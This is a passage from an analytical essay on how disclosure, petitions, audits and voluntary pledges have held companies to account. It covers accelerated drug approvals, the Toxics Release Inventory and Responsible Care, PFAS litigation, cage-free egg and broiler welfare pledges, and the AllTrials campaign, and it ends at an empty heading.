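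Some activists who had fought for quick approval now had doubts. In 1994 TAG complained that companies were neglecting their follow-up trials and might prefer to keep making mediocre drugs rather than develop new kinds. It proposed that companies run large trials and give the drugs to other patients free in the meantime. Project Inform and many other groups defended the existing policy because their members needed drugs immediately.

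TAG was right to worry. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those were past their original completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. Public insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. A separate study of approvals from 2012 to 2021, reported by RAPS, found that companies completed fewer than half of the trials on time. That result is worse partly because it includes trials that finished late, while the inspector general counted only trials that were still unfinished.

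The deadline test explains the delays well. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has a one-in-three chance of failing its confirmatory trial. If failure would end sales, each year of delay protects about $67 million in expected revenue. The company already has FDA approval, and the agency is reluctant to take a drug away from patients who believe it works.

The benefit to patients is harder to measure, and most of the data concern cancer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 166 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The paper cites earlier research which found that the programme brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner. But only a third of the confirmatory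 trials behind the 102 conversions showed that patients lived longer. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* found that 19 of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 had not improved survival or quality of life after more than five years. Results for another seven were not yet available.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must also report progress every six months, and the procedure for withdrawing a drug is clearer, according to HCPLive. The first change matters most, because it makes the company start paying for the trial while it still needs the FDA's approval.

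Past approvals suggest how much this might help. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years if the trial was already running, and 5.6 years if it was not. But the law will probably not halve the delay. The drugs with the greatest benefits also finished fastest, so some companies may have started late because they expected poor results.

Follow-up studies can also stall outside this programme. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 despite objections from its own experts, and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to Hilzenrath (2026) in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Meanwhile, the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug may have caused. In April 2026 it proposed withdrawing its approval.

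### Petitions to withdraw unsafe drugs

The consumer group Public Citizen, which joined a lawsuit against AI companies in November 2026, has spent half a century asking the FDA to remove dangerous drugs. Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and the doctor Sidney Wolfe led its health research for about four decades. Its main tool is the citizen petition, which anyone can file. Staff collect evidence from medical journals, reports of side effects and FDA reviews, and explain why a drug's risks outweigh its benefits. The agency must respond within 180 days, though it may reply only that it needs more time. If it refuses or stalls, the petitioner can sue. Public Citizen also publishes its warnings, so patients and doctors can stop using a drug before the FDA decides.

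| Drug | Use | Petition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Diabetes | 1977 | The government suspended sales within months |
| Propoxyphene (Darvon) | Pain | 1978, again in 2006 | Withdrawn in 2010 |
| Troglitazone (Rezulin) | Diabetes | 1998 | Withdrawn in 2000 |
| Sibutramine (Meridia) | Weight loss | 2002, again in 2009 | FDA refused in 2005; withdrawn in 2010 |
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Cholesterol | 2004 | FDA refused in 2005; still on sale |

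Well-known cases like these are a poor guide to how often petitions succeed, and even in the successes Public Citizen was seldom the only cause. Rezulin had already left the British market before the petition, and by 2000 American patients had two newer drugs of the same type. Sales of Meridia finally ended when a large trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people with heart disease. With Darvon, the FDA turned down the second petition in 2009 but ordered the manufacturer to study the drug's effects on the heart. That study found dangerous changes in heart rhythm, and the drug was off the market the next year. The case shows that a follow-up study, if the company completes it, can get a drug withdrawn after decades of petitions have failed.

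Petitioners can also be wrong. Public Citizen petitioned against Crestor, arguing that it was more dangerous to muscles and kidneys than similar drugs. The FDA disagreed, and a large trial published in 2008 found that Crestor prevented heart attacks and strokes. If the petition had succeeded, it would have kept a good drug from patients, the same kind of harm ACT UP had fought the FDA over.

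## Pollution data: the chemical industry's voluntary programme

Public Citizen could build its petitions on side-effect reports and the FDA's own reviews, but people who lived near American chemical plants had no such records, because nobody tracked toxic emissions until 1987. Campaigners won a law that made companies disclose their emissions, and the industry set up a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, to win back public trust. The law applied to plants inside and outside the programme, so researchers could later use the data to check whether members did any better than non-members.

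### The right-to-know law

On 3 December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a poison used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Eight months later a leak of the same chemical from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent 134 people to hospital, according to PBS's *Trade Secrets*.

The campaign for disclosure began before either accident. The journalist Cristine Russell traces it to the 1970s, and by 1982 ten states had given workers the right to find out about the toxic chemicals they handled. According to *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante 1998), a report for the campaign group U.S. PIRG, 21 states had some kind of right-to-know law by 1985. After Bhopal, local groups pressed for a federal law. One of them, Ohio Citizen Action, describes a national campaign for a law based on Ohio's in *Toxic Chemical Right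 to Know Laws*, an account of its own work.

The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, opposed the law. In 1985 the House of Representatives voted on an amendment requiring companies to publicly report significant emissions of cancer-causing and other extremely hazardous chemicals. It passed by 212 votes to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund* (1985). With a margin that small, campaigners could fairly claim that their work was decisive, but the news from Bhopal was decisive too.

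Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The act required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report each year how much of about 300 listed chemicals they released into the air, water and land, but it did not limit those releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. More than 19,000 plants filed the first reports in July 1988, and the agency published its first national summary in June 1989, according to EPA (2015).

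Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Some of that fall may not have been real, because plants estimate their own figures and the government can check very few of them. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, describes many errors in the data, including plants whose reported total releases were smaller than the sum of the components. Researchers widely regard the first year's figures as unreliable.

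### How share prices and emissions moved

Economists first looked for an effect on investors. An event study predicts how a company's shares would have moved on a given day, based on how they usually move with the market, and treats any difference as a reaction to that day's news. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) used this method to study the first release of the data in June 1989. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

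Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, then found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This suggests that investors punished polluters and managers responded. But the companies with the biggest share price falls may also have had the most embarrassing emissions figures, and managers could have acted on the embarrassment alone.

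Bui found a more basic problem: an event study normally counts each company's share price as separate evidence, but the bad news about every company in the inventory came out on the same day. If unrelated news had also pushed down polluting industries' shares that day, the test would have counted one coincidence hundreds of times. When Bui corrected for this among oil companies, those that reported releases did no worse than those that didn't. The correction covered only one industry, so Hamilton's result may still hold in others.

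Bui also studied why oil refineries' toxic emissions fell. They fell as refineries spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the government already regulated, so much of the improvement was a by-product of older rules. Refineries also emitted less in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxic releases. Bui thinks the inventory probably worked mainly by giving state and local officials the information they needed to write stricter rules.

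Other findings also count against investors as the main cause. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that after the EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list, plants owned by private firms, which have no publicly traded shares to fall, improved faster than plants owned by publicly traded firms. House buyers don't seem to have reacted much either. Bui and a colleague found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts.

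According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, investors marked chemical companies down when emissions rose but did not reward them when emissions fell. Bui describes a study by Khanna and colleagues of chemical companies whose shares dropped after repeated announcements. These companies released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere. A company can improve a published figure by moving the problem somewhere the figure doesn't cover.

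### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The chemical industry's reputation was poor even before the release data came out. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The association launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

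In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted only about seven American trade associations, out of thousands, with environmental codes. Most were in industries such as chemicals, oil and timber, which sell mainly to other businesses. The public sees the accidents in these industries but seldom the benefits. Drug companies also make chemicals that can kill people, but patients notice when a medicine works, and the industry felt no need for a code.

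The association required all its members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, to take part. They accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which between them contained more than 100 management practices:

- Community awareness and emergency response
- Pollution prevention
- Process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks
- Employee health and safety
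- Distribution
- Product stewardship, which extends a company's responsibility to how its suppliers and customers handle chemicals

The codes set no targets for results. The pollution prevention code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. At first, only the consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and began giving the names of slow companies to a committee of its board, whose members urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association never expelled one, and one board member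 called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 2000 the association decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance, but it shared the ranking only with members.

The association's president had told critics that they could track the industry and so did not need to trust it. In 1998 U.S. PIRG tested this by having staff and volunteers telephone 187 member plants in 25 states with seven basic questions about their chemicals. They could not reach anyone to answer at 39% of the plants, and only 22% answered all seven questions. The callers had chosen the plants with the largest reported releases in each state, so the results may not describe a typical member. The association advertised its openness, but LaPlante also reports that it had sued the EPA to keep 152 chemicals off the inventory, which would have limited what plants had to disclose.

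### Testing members against non-members

The law professor Neil Gunningham pointed out the programme's collective action problems as early as 1994, in *Policing Pollution*. The release inventory made it possible to look for the effects of these problems, because it covered plants that accounted for more than 95% of the industry's production, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme, and its figures began in 1987, before the programme did.

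King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The inventory listed both food colouring and phosgene, a gas used as a weapon, so a simple total of pounds would have been misleading. They weighted each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency action. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

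Companies that joined tended to be large and well known. The researchers measured fame by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised. Members were also dirtier than expected for their size and branch of the industry, as the theory of adverse selection suggests. After 1990, they improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

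This result became weaker when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. The comparison removes any lasting differences between companies, but it relies on the few that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. They found no clear difference between members and non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed its members' progress in cutting pollution, and neither method gave any sign that it sped up that progress.

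The larger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution most want the good publicity, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme has no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring.

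In one of their examples, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Nobody has put new pressure on that plant, so a change in its pollution is more likely to be an effect of membership. Economists call this kind of reason for joining an instrumental variable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used others, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

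Their working paper covered 1,523 companies with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to 5%, with a plausible range from 2% less to 12% more. Most of the original gap was therefore due to the kind of company that joined, not to membership itself.

The working paper also gives a figure of 7% to 9%, while the published version of 2013 is best known for a figure of 15.9%. They measure different things:

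| Version | Measure, weighted by toxicity | Plants | Members compared with similar non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, main result | Air pollution per employee, all years | 2,735 | 5% higher, but could be zero |
| Working paper, by period | Air pollution per employee in 1990–95, 1990–92 or 1999–2001 | 2,735 | 7% to 9% higher, with weak statistical support |
| Published article | Amount of pollution, all years | 3,278 | 15.9% higher |
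| Published article | Pollution intensity, all years | 3,278 | 15.1% higher |

The 5% and the 15.1% are the most comparable figures, since both are averages for pollution relative to a plant's size. The estimate tripled between the two versions, so its exact size deserves little weight. The 15.9% figure does not mean that members' pollution was rising. Plants in the published study cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the gap amounts to three to four years of lost progress.

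Counting employees is a crude way to allow for a plant's size. If members automated faster than non-members, their pollution per worker would rise even if they released no more per tonne of product. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, which may not be true where plants share engineers. The working paper found some support for the optimists' view that the worst performers have the most to learn. The programme did less harm at dirtier plants and may have helped a few of them, but it clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of members' plants.

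### Accidents and the industry's reply

These results concern only one of the programme's six codes. The industry created the programme after a deadly accident, and the same two economists found that it did much better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again corrected for which companies joined. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Membership reduced these by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

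The size of this effect is also uncertain. When the researchers instead matched each member's plant with a similar non-member's, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, though even that would have saved $180 million a year. Their main method also gave a larger reduction for process safety accidents and breaches of the codes, 5.75 per 100 plants, than for all accidents together. One category of accidents should not normally fall by more than the total, so the estimates probably depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model.

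A company that has an explosion loses equipment, production and sometimes staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Managers therefore had their own reasons to follow good safety advice, whether or not anyone enforced it. Accidents also attract much more press coverage than a failure to cut emissions by a few per cent.

Investors seem to have thought more highly of the industry once the programme existed. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. Investors may have correctly judged other members to be safer, or the programme may have worked as the "smoke screen" King and Lenox had feared.

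The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, defends the programme mainly on its safety record. The council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recorded injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017, and that members are five times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical business overall. Its *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) adds that the most serious process safety events are down by 24%.

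These figures show that members' plants are fairly safe places to work, but they cannot show that Responsible Care made them so, because a modern chemical plant may have fewer people doing heavy manual work than a car factory or a sawmill. The council made almost the same comparison in 2023, when it put members at nearly five times better than manufacturing, so the gap has hardly changed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) covers the whole industry. It reports that the board, which investigates chemical accidents for the government, has sent staff to more than 180 incidents since 1998, involving over 220 deaths. The report does not separate members from non-members, so the two sets of figures cannot show whether Responsible Care made plants safer.

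The American Chemistry Council's own figures show modest progress on pollution. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 2024 edition gave a 2% rise, but 14% more plants were reporting, so emissions per plant fell by about a tenth, though some of the additional plants may have been small.

### Outside auditors

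In 2002 the council announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. By then its codes required little that the law didn't. Laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The new system began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They must renew their certificates every three years.

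King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties, and certification put part of that idea into practice. The 2019 version of Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's certification study followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. It found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

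Failing to find an effect does not prove there was none. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement is hard to detect. Some companies may also have started improving when the council announced the change in 2002, which would improve the results for the years before 2005 and make the effect of certification look smaller.

But a simpler explanation is that the council added auditors without limiting how much pollution companies may release. The auditors confirm that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a company that sets itself an easy goal and meets it can pass. Outside checking helps most when the promise is specific.

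### PFAS and the courts

The release inventory covers only the chemicals on its list, which in 1998, LaPlante noted, included just over 600 of the 72,000 synthetic chemicals on the market. For decades it left out PFAS, a large family of long-lasting compounds that manufacturers use in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and people nearby unknowingly drank it in their water.

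Residents learned through a lawsuit that PFOA was in their drinking water. In 1999 the lawyer Robert Bilott sued DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying, and obtained internal documents showing that the company had known about the contamination since the 1980s. Bilott then brought a class action for the residents. DuPont settled in 2004 and agreed to pay for water filters and for a panel of three independent scientists to study whether PFOA made people ill. If the panel found a probable link to a disease, DuPont could no longer dispute in court that PFOA was capable of causing it.

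Under this agreement, unlike Responsible Care, outsiders judged the facts, and their verdict automatically exposed the company to claims for damages. Nearly 70,000 residents gave blood samples and health information. By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had created from its chemicals business, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

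Public disclosure followed much later. Congress used a defence spending law to put PFAS on the inventory, and EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* records that the agency's June 2020 rule added 172 of them. In 2023 another manufacturer, 3M, agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion, in instalments until 2036, towards testing for PFAS and removing them. The money does not compensate people who became ill from drinking the water, many of whom are still pursuing their own claims.

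## Audits of company pledges: eggs, chicken and clinical trials

Responsible Care's auditors had no emissions targets to check companies against. Pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens are easier to audit. Most name a goal and a date, so anyone can ask on that date whether the company has met the goal. The fulfilment rate is the share of pledges due by a given date that companies have carried out.

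Much the same groups used much the same tactics to win company pledges to the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. By February 2026 companies had met 64% of the egg pledges that were due and 6% of the chicken pledges. Since the campaigners were largely the same, the gap probably has more to do with what they asked for than with how well they campaigned.

### How campaigners count kept promises

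Companies made most cage-free pledges between 2015 and 2017. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) describes how a coalition of animal welfare groups won a pledge from the retailer Costco. After talks failed in 2015, the groups used protests, newspaper adverts, petitions, shareholder pressure and undercover footage from Costco's supply chain. Costco made its pledge that December, and by September 2018 it reported that 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the US were cage-free.

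According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence for animal advocates, a 2018 study by Founders Pledge found that many large companies announced pledges right after campaigns, sometimes in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that new pledges stopped when no campaigns were running. This is fairly good evidence that campaigns produced the pledges, but it doesn't show that the pledges changed farms.

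Campaign groups enter each pledge into a public database called Chicken Watch, and an administrator reviews the entries. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 groups, uses the database to publish a yearly count. Its *2022 Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) sorts pledges by whether companies have fulfilled them, reported partial progress or reported nothing. A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Advocates check the announcement by reading company reports, asking a supplier or relying on an outside audit, so the count depends partly on what companies say about themselves.

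By April 2024, companies had met 89% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2023. By July 2025, they had met 92% of those due by the end of 2024, and Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, wrote that this record "bodes well" for the future. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025, and by February 2026 companies had met only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025. If about as many pledges were due in 2025 as in all earlier years combined, companies had met about 36% of the 2025 pledges.

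The early record was misleading because the companies that chose early deadlines were probably those that found the change easy. Faunalytics notes that many others set their dates in response to campaign pressure, or adopted a common benchmark, without working out how long the change would take. A thousand deadlines in one year also made it harder for campaigners to punish any single company, so the chance of a new campaign fell just as most of the pledges came due.

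The 64% figure has probably risen since February, because some companies fulfil their pledges late. The rate for pledges due by 2023 later rose from 89% to 93%, according to a discussion of *89% of cage-free egg commitments*. The timing of a count therefore affects its result. When Carley Betts, the alliance's director, announced the 92% figure, a reader noted that companies had been given until July to comply, three months longer than in the previous count. Betts replied that workload had caused the delay and that an April count would also have shown a rise.

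### Companies and hens

The fulfilment rate counts every company equally. Suppose nine café chains use a million eggs a year each and one supermarket sells 91 million. If the cafés keep their pledges and the supermarket doesn't, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but the kept pledges cover only 9% of the eggs. A reader raised this objection with Betts and suggested counting hens or eggs instead. The objection has some merit, since supermarkets sell more than half of American eggs and several of the largest have backed away from their pledges.

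Counting only the companies that have fulfilled their pledges can also hide progress, since it leaves out a chain that has switched 80% of its eggs. Bollard and Buckland estimate that seven companies behind on their pledges, including Walmart, Kroger and Marriott, each use or sell at least 25% cage-free eggs, together enough to keep more than 30 million hens out of cages. They add that state laws may be the main reason.

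The share of hens that are cage-free gives a better picture of conditions on farms. About 46% of American hens were cage-free by early 2026, up from between 6% and 13% a decade earlier, depending on the source. One researcher had estimated that 75% would have to be cage-free for companies to meet their pledges. Worldwide, the share is about 16%. But a national total can't show which companies kept their pledges, or how much of the change they would have made without them.

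Some other details affect the rate:

- An entry in Chicken Watch may cover a whole corporation or only one of its brands. *Corporate commitments breakdown*, an analysis of 1,846 entries, also found some mistakes in the data.
- Some companies use egg credits, which means paying for extra cage-free eggs in one place to offset caged eggs in another. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) counted the travel retailer Lagardère as 100% cage-free worldwide, although only 62% of its eggs in Asia were physically cage-free.
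- Companies withdraw pledges. Albertsons and Marriott quietly removed their promises to reach 100%. If a database drops withdrawn pledges, its fulfilment rate goes up when companies give up.

### Why many grocers missed the deadline

Walmart said its customers and suppliers had not kept pace with its plans. Kroger said its customers were switching to cage-free eggs slowly, which may well be true. In one American study, 55% of shoppers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs, 26% would pay about $2.50 more a dozen and 19% would pay about $3.70 more. But Kroger had promised to stop selling caged eggs, whatever its customers preferred.

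Target blamed the price of cage-free eggs, but the comparison of its Chicago and Michigan stores showed that they were much cheaper where the law left shoppers no caged eggs to buy. Bollard and Buckland found the same pattern at every other chain they checked. In most states, the chains charged between $1 (Kroger) and $2.50 (Publix) more for a dozen cage-free eggs than for a dozen caged ones. In states that ban caged eggs, cage-free eggs cost the same as caged eggs elsewhere. Bollard and Buckland support the campaigns, and they did this check quickly, while bird flu was disrupting prices. Faunalytics gives a much smaller American premium of 21 to 23 cents. If the larger premiums are typical, the high price is largely the grocers' choice.

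US Foods, a distributor, and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A blamed bird flu. But neither had made much progress before the outbreak, and the supply of caged eggs has fallen more than the supply of cage-free eggs. In a survey published in January 2025, almost all the large American egg producers that responded expected no shortages of cage-free eggs over the next two years, or only brief ones.

The companies that kept their promises include McDonald's and Starbucks. Their customers see the price of a breakfast sandwich or a cake, not of the egg in it, so these companies weren't charging a premium for cage-free eggs that they could lose by switching entirely to them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Costco and Amazon sell eggs by the dozen and also kept their promises, while Subway, which sells sandwiches, stopped reporting its progress.

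State laws have achieved some of what the pledges were meant to achieve. Ten states have banned battery cages, the sale of caged eggs or both, and a grocer in a state with a sales ban has to comply whether or not it made a pledge. Laws can be delayed too. In 2025 Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days and Arizona postponed its own by seven years. The European Commission also missed the 2023 deadline it had set for proposing an end to cages.

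When a company misses its deadline, campaigners usually ask for a new one. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize postponed its cage-free deadline from 2025 to 2032, then recommitted to the new date after a campaign. Faunalytics calls this a success, but the campaign seems to have secured the delayed date without making it any earlier.

### Why companies dropped the chicken pledge

As written, the Better Chicken Commitment looks more durable than a cage-free pledge. According to World Animal Protection's *18 companies drop the Better Chicken Commitment*, companies must keep no more than 30 kilograms of bird per square metre, provide natural light and perches, use less painful methods of slaughter and switch to slower-growing breeds. They must also pay for third-party audits and publish their progress every year.

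By February 2026, 76% of the companies with chicken pledges due by 2025 had published nothing about their progress. A company that expects to break its pledge has little reason to keep a promise to report on it unless there is a penalty for not reporting. Companies had met 35% of the pledges due in Europe but only 1% of those due in North America.

Breed was the main obstacle to the chicken pledges. Modern chickens reach slaughter weight in just over a month, and many grow so fast that they struggle to walk, so extra space and perches do them little good. Slower-growing birds need more feed and time, and a farm raising them produces less meat. In Britain, many companies gave chickens more space and better living conditions but would not change the breed. Egg pledges asked for only one change, so companies could not make the cheaper changes and skip the expensive one.

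Cost alone doesn't explain the gap, since meeting the chicken standard raises production costs by 6% to 22%, while American producers put the extra cost of cage-free eggs at 8% to 19% or more. The increase matters less to most restaurants, where eggs are a minor ingredient, than to KFC, Popeyes and Wingstop, where chicken is nearly the whole business. The egg campaign also began about a decade earlier and was backed by laws.

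American restaurants had signalled in advance that they would not comply. In *Better Chicken Commitment presents unreachable goal for many restaurants* (2023), the National Restaurant Association blamed the pandemic, cited an estimate that slower-growing breeds would cost producers $9 billion, and complained that the groups behind the commitment wanted to end animal farming altogether. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts that a firm will resist if it thinks conceding will only bring further demands. The association was partly right about the campaigners, since World Animal Protection, which had helped to win pledges from KFC and Nando's, now calls for an end to factory farming.

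On 20 February 2026 Poultry News reported that 18 British restaurant brands, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, had left the commitment. Eight businesses own them, according to Poultry World, and all eight joined a new industry body, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which does not require a change of breed. The businesses said that slower-growing birds need more feed and so cause more greenhouse gas emissions. Compassion in World Farming, one of the groups behind the commitment, replied that suitable chicken was already on sale and that it had offered companies more time.

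The companies dropped a pledge that outsiders had written and chose to regulate themselves instead. Leaving together also made it easier to break their word, because the criticism was spread among them. World Animal Protection concluded that voluntary commitments are not enough and asked the government to ban fast-growing breeds. The British government has so far said only that it will support voluntary efforts to phase them out, while Norway committed in January 2026 to ending their use.

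Companies in the Netherlands did change breeds. In 2012 several large Dutch retailers decided to stop selling conventional chicken, and Faunalytics reports that the country's whole chicken industry now exceeds the Better Chicken standard. When the main retailers make the change together, none has to worry that a rival will undercut it with cheaper birds.

### Did the egg pledges change farms?

Mendez and Peacock tried to measure how much the pledges themselves changed farms. They tested whether the share of hens in cage-free housing rose as more companies made pledges covering a country, using data on 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. They adjusted for laws against cages, birds killed in bird flu outbreaks, and changes that affected every country in the same year. They also adjusted for lasting differences between countries, such as richer or more sympathetic consumers.

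Each additional pledge was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of cage-free hens, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.06. That increase is small, but it can affect many hens. In 2017, 16 companies made pledges covering Canada. By this estimate, those pledges would raise the cage-free share by 0.56 points, or about 147,000 of the country's 26 million hens.

Companies might make pledges because cage-free eggs are already easy to buy, rather than the pledges increasing supply. To check for this, Mendez and Peacock used the number of pressure campaigns as an instrumental variable, the method Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used for chemical plants. Campaigns lead to pledges but rarely target egg farmers, so they should affect farms only through the pledges they win. The test showed no sign of reverse causation, and Mendez and Peacock left the instrument out of their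 main estimate. But the check is weak, because the effect of pledges in the test was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The instrument may also be imperfect, because undercover footage from a campaign could influence farmers directly.

The result also depends on the choice of statistical model:

| Model | Effect of one more pledge | Effect of a law against cages |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, which keeps the share between 0% and 100% | 0.035 points | 0.04 points, could easily be chance |
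| Simpler linear model | 0.014 points, could easily be chance | 5.2 points |

Mendez and Peacock prefer the first model because a share must lie between 0% and 100%, and a straight line ignores those limits. That is a good reason, but a finding that pledges matter and laws barely do should hold when the model changes, and this one doesn't. The small effect of laws in the main model is also hard to interpret because the study groups total bans with the European Union's 2012 ban on battery cages, which still allows larger "enriched" cages. Farmers could therefore obey some of these laws without going cage-free.

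The study counts a small chain's pledge the same as Walmart's because it lacks data on how many eggs each company uses. It has no data on egg prices in most countries, and it ends in 2018, before most of the pledges' deadlines. These gaps could make the estimate too high or too low. Mendez and Peacock disclose a relationship between their institutions and The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups, though they published their analysis plan in advance and made most of their data public.

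Nearly 500 companies with American operations had made pledges by 2022. At 0.035 percentage points each, these pledges would account for a rise of about 17 points in the cage-free share, roughly half of the actual rise since 2015 or a little less. This estimate is rough because it applies an average from 44 countries to one unusual country and a later period.

### AllTrials and the missing results

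Around 2013, researchers were not publishing the results of about half of all clinical trials. Trials with favourable results were more likely to be published, so doctors saw an overly positive picture of many drugs. Campaigners for open medical research have used a voluntary promise, a legal duty and a public ranking to address this problem.

In January 2013 the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre, the charity Sense about Science, the medical journal BMJ and several other organisations launched AllTrials. Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign* calls on researchers to register every trial, past and present, and report its full methods and results. The campaign also wanted companies to release their clinical study reports, the long formal documents that contain far more detail than a journal article.

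GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was the first drug company to sign up to the AllTrials campaign, in February 2013, according to The BMJ's *GSK backs campaign for disclosure of trial data* (2013). Eight months earlier it had been fined a record $3 billion in the US, partly for withholding safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia, as The Independent's *GSK to publish clinical trial data for drugs* reported. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that a company with a poor reputation gains most from publishing everything. RAPS's *GSK to publish results of all clinical trials* noted that no other major drug or device company had followed. The US industry's lobby group had criticised the campaign two days before GSK joined, according to i-Base's *Update on AllTrials campaign for publication of full research results*.

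More than 700 organisations eventually joined, most of them medical societies, patient groups and research funders. Some had power over drug companies. The BMJ, for example, announced that it would publish drug trials only from sponsors who agreed to share their data on request, according to CIDRAP's *GSK announces support for clinical trial transparency*.

Goldacre's group then audited and ranked the companies' written policies on openness and found that their promises varied widely, according to AllTrials. An audit of policies can embarrass a company that promises less than its rivals, but it cannot show whether any company keeps its promises. To check that, the group had to count the trial results that companies reported.

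### Europe's public ranking

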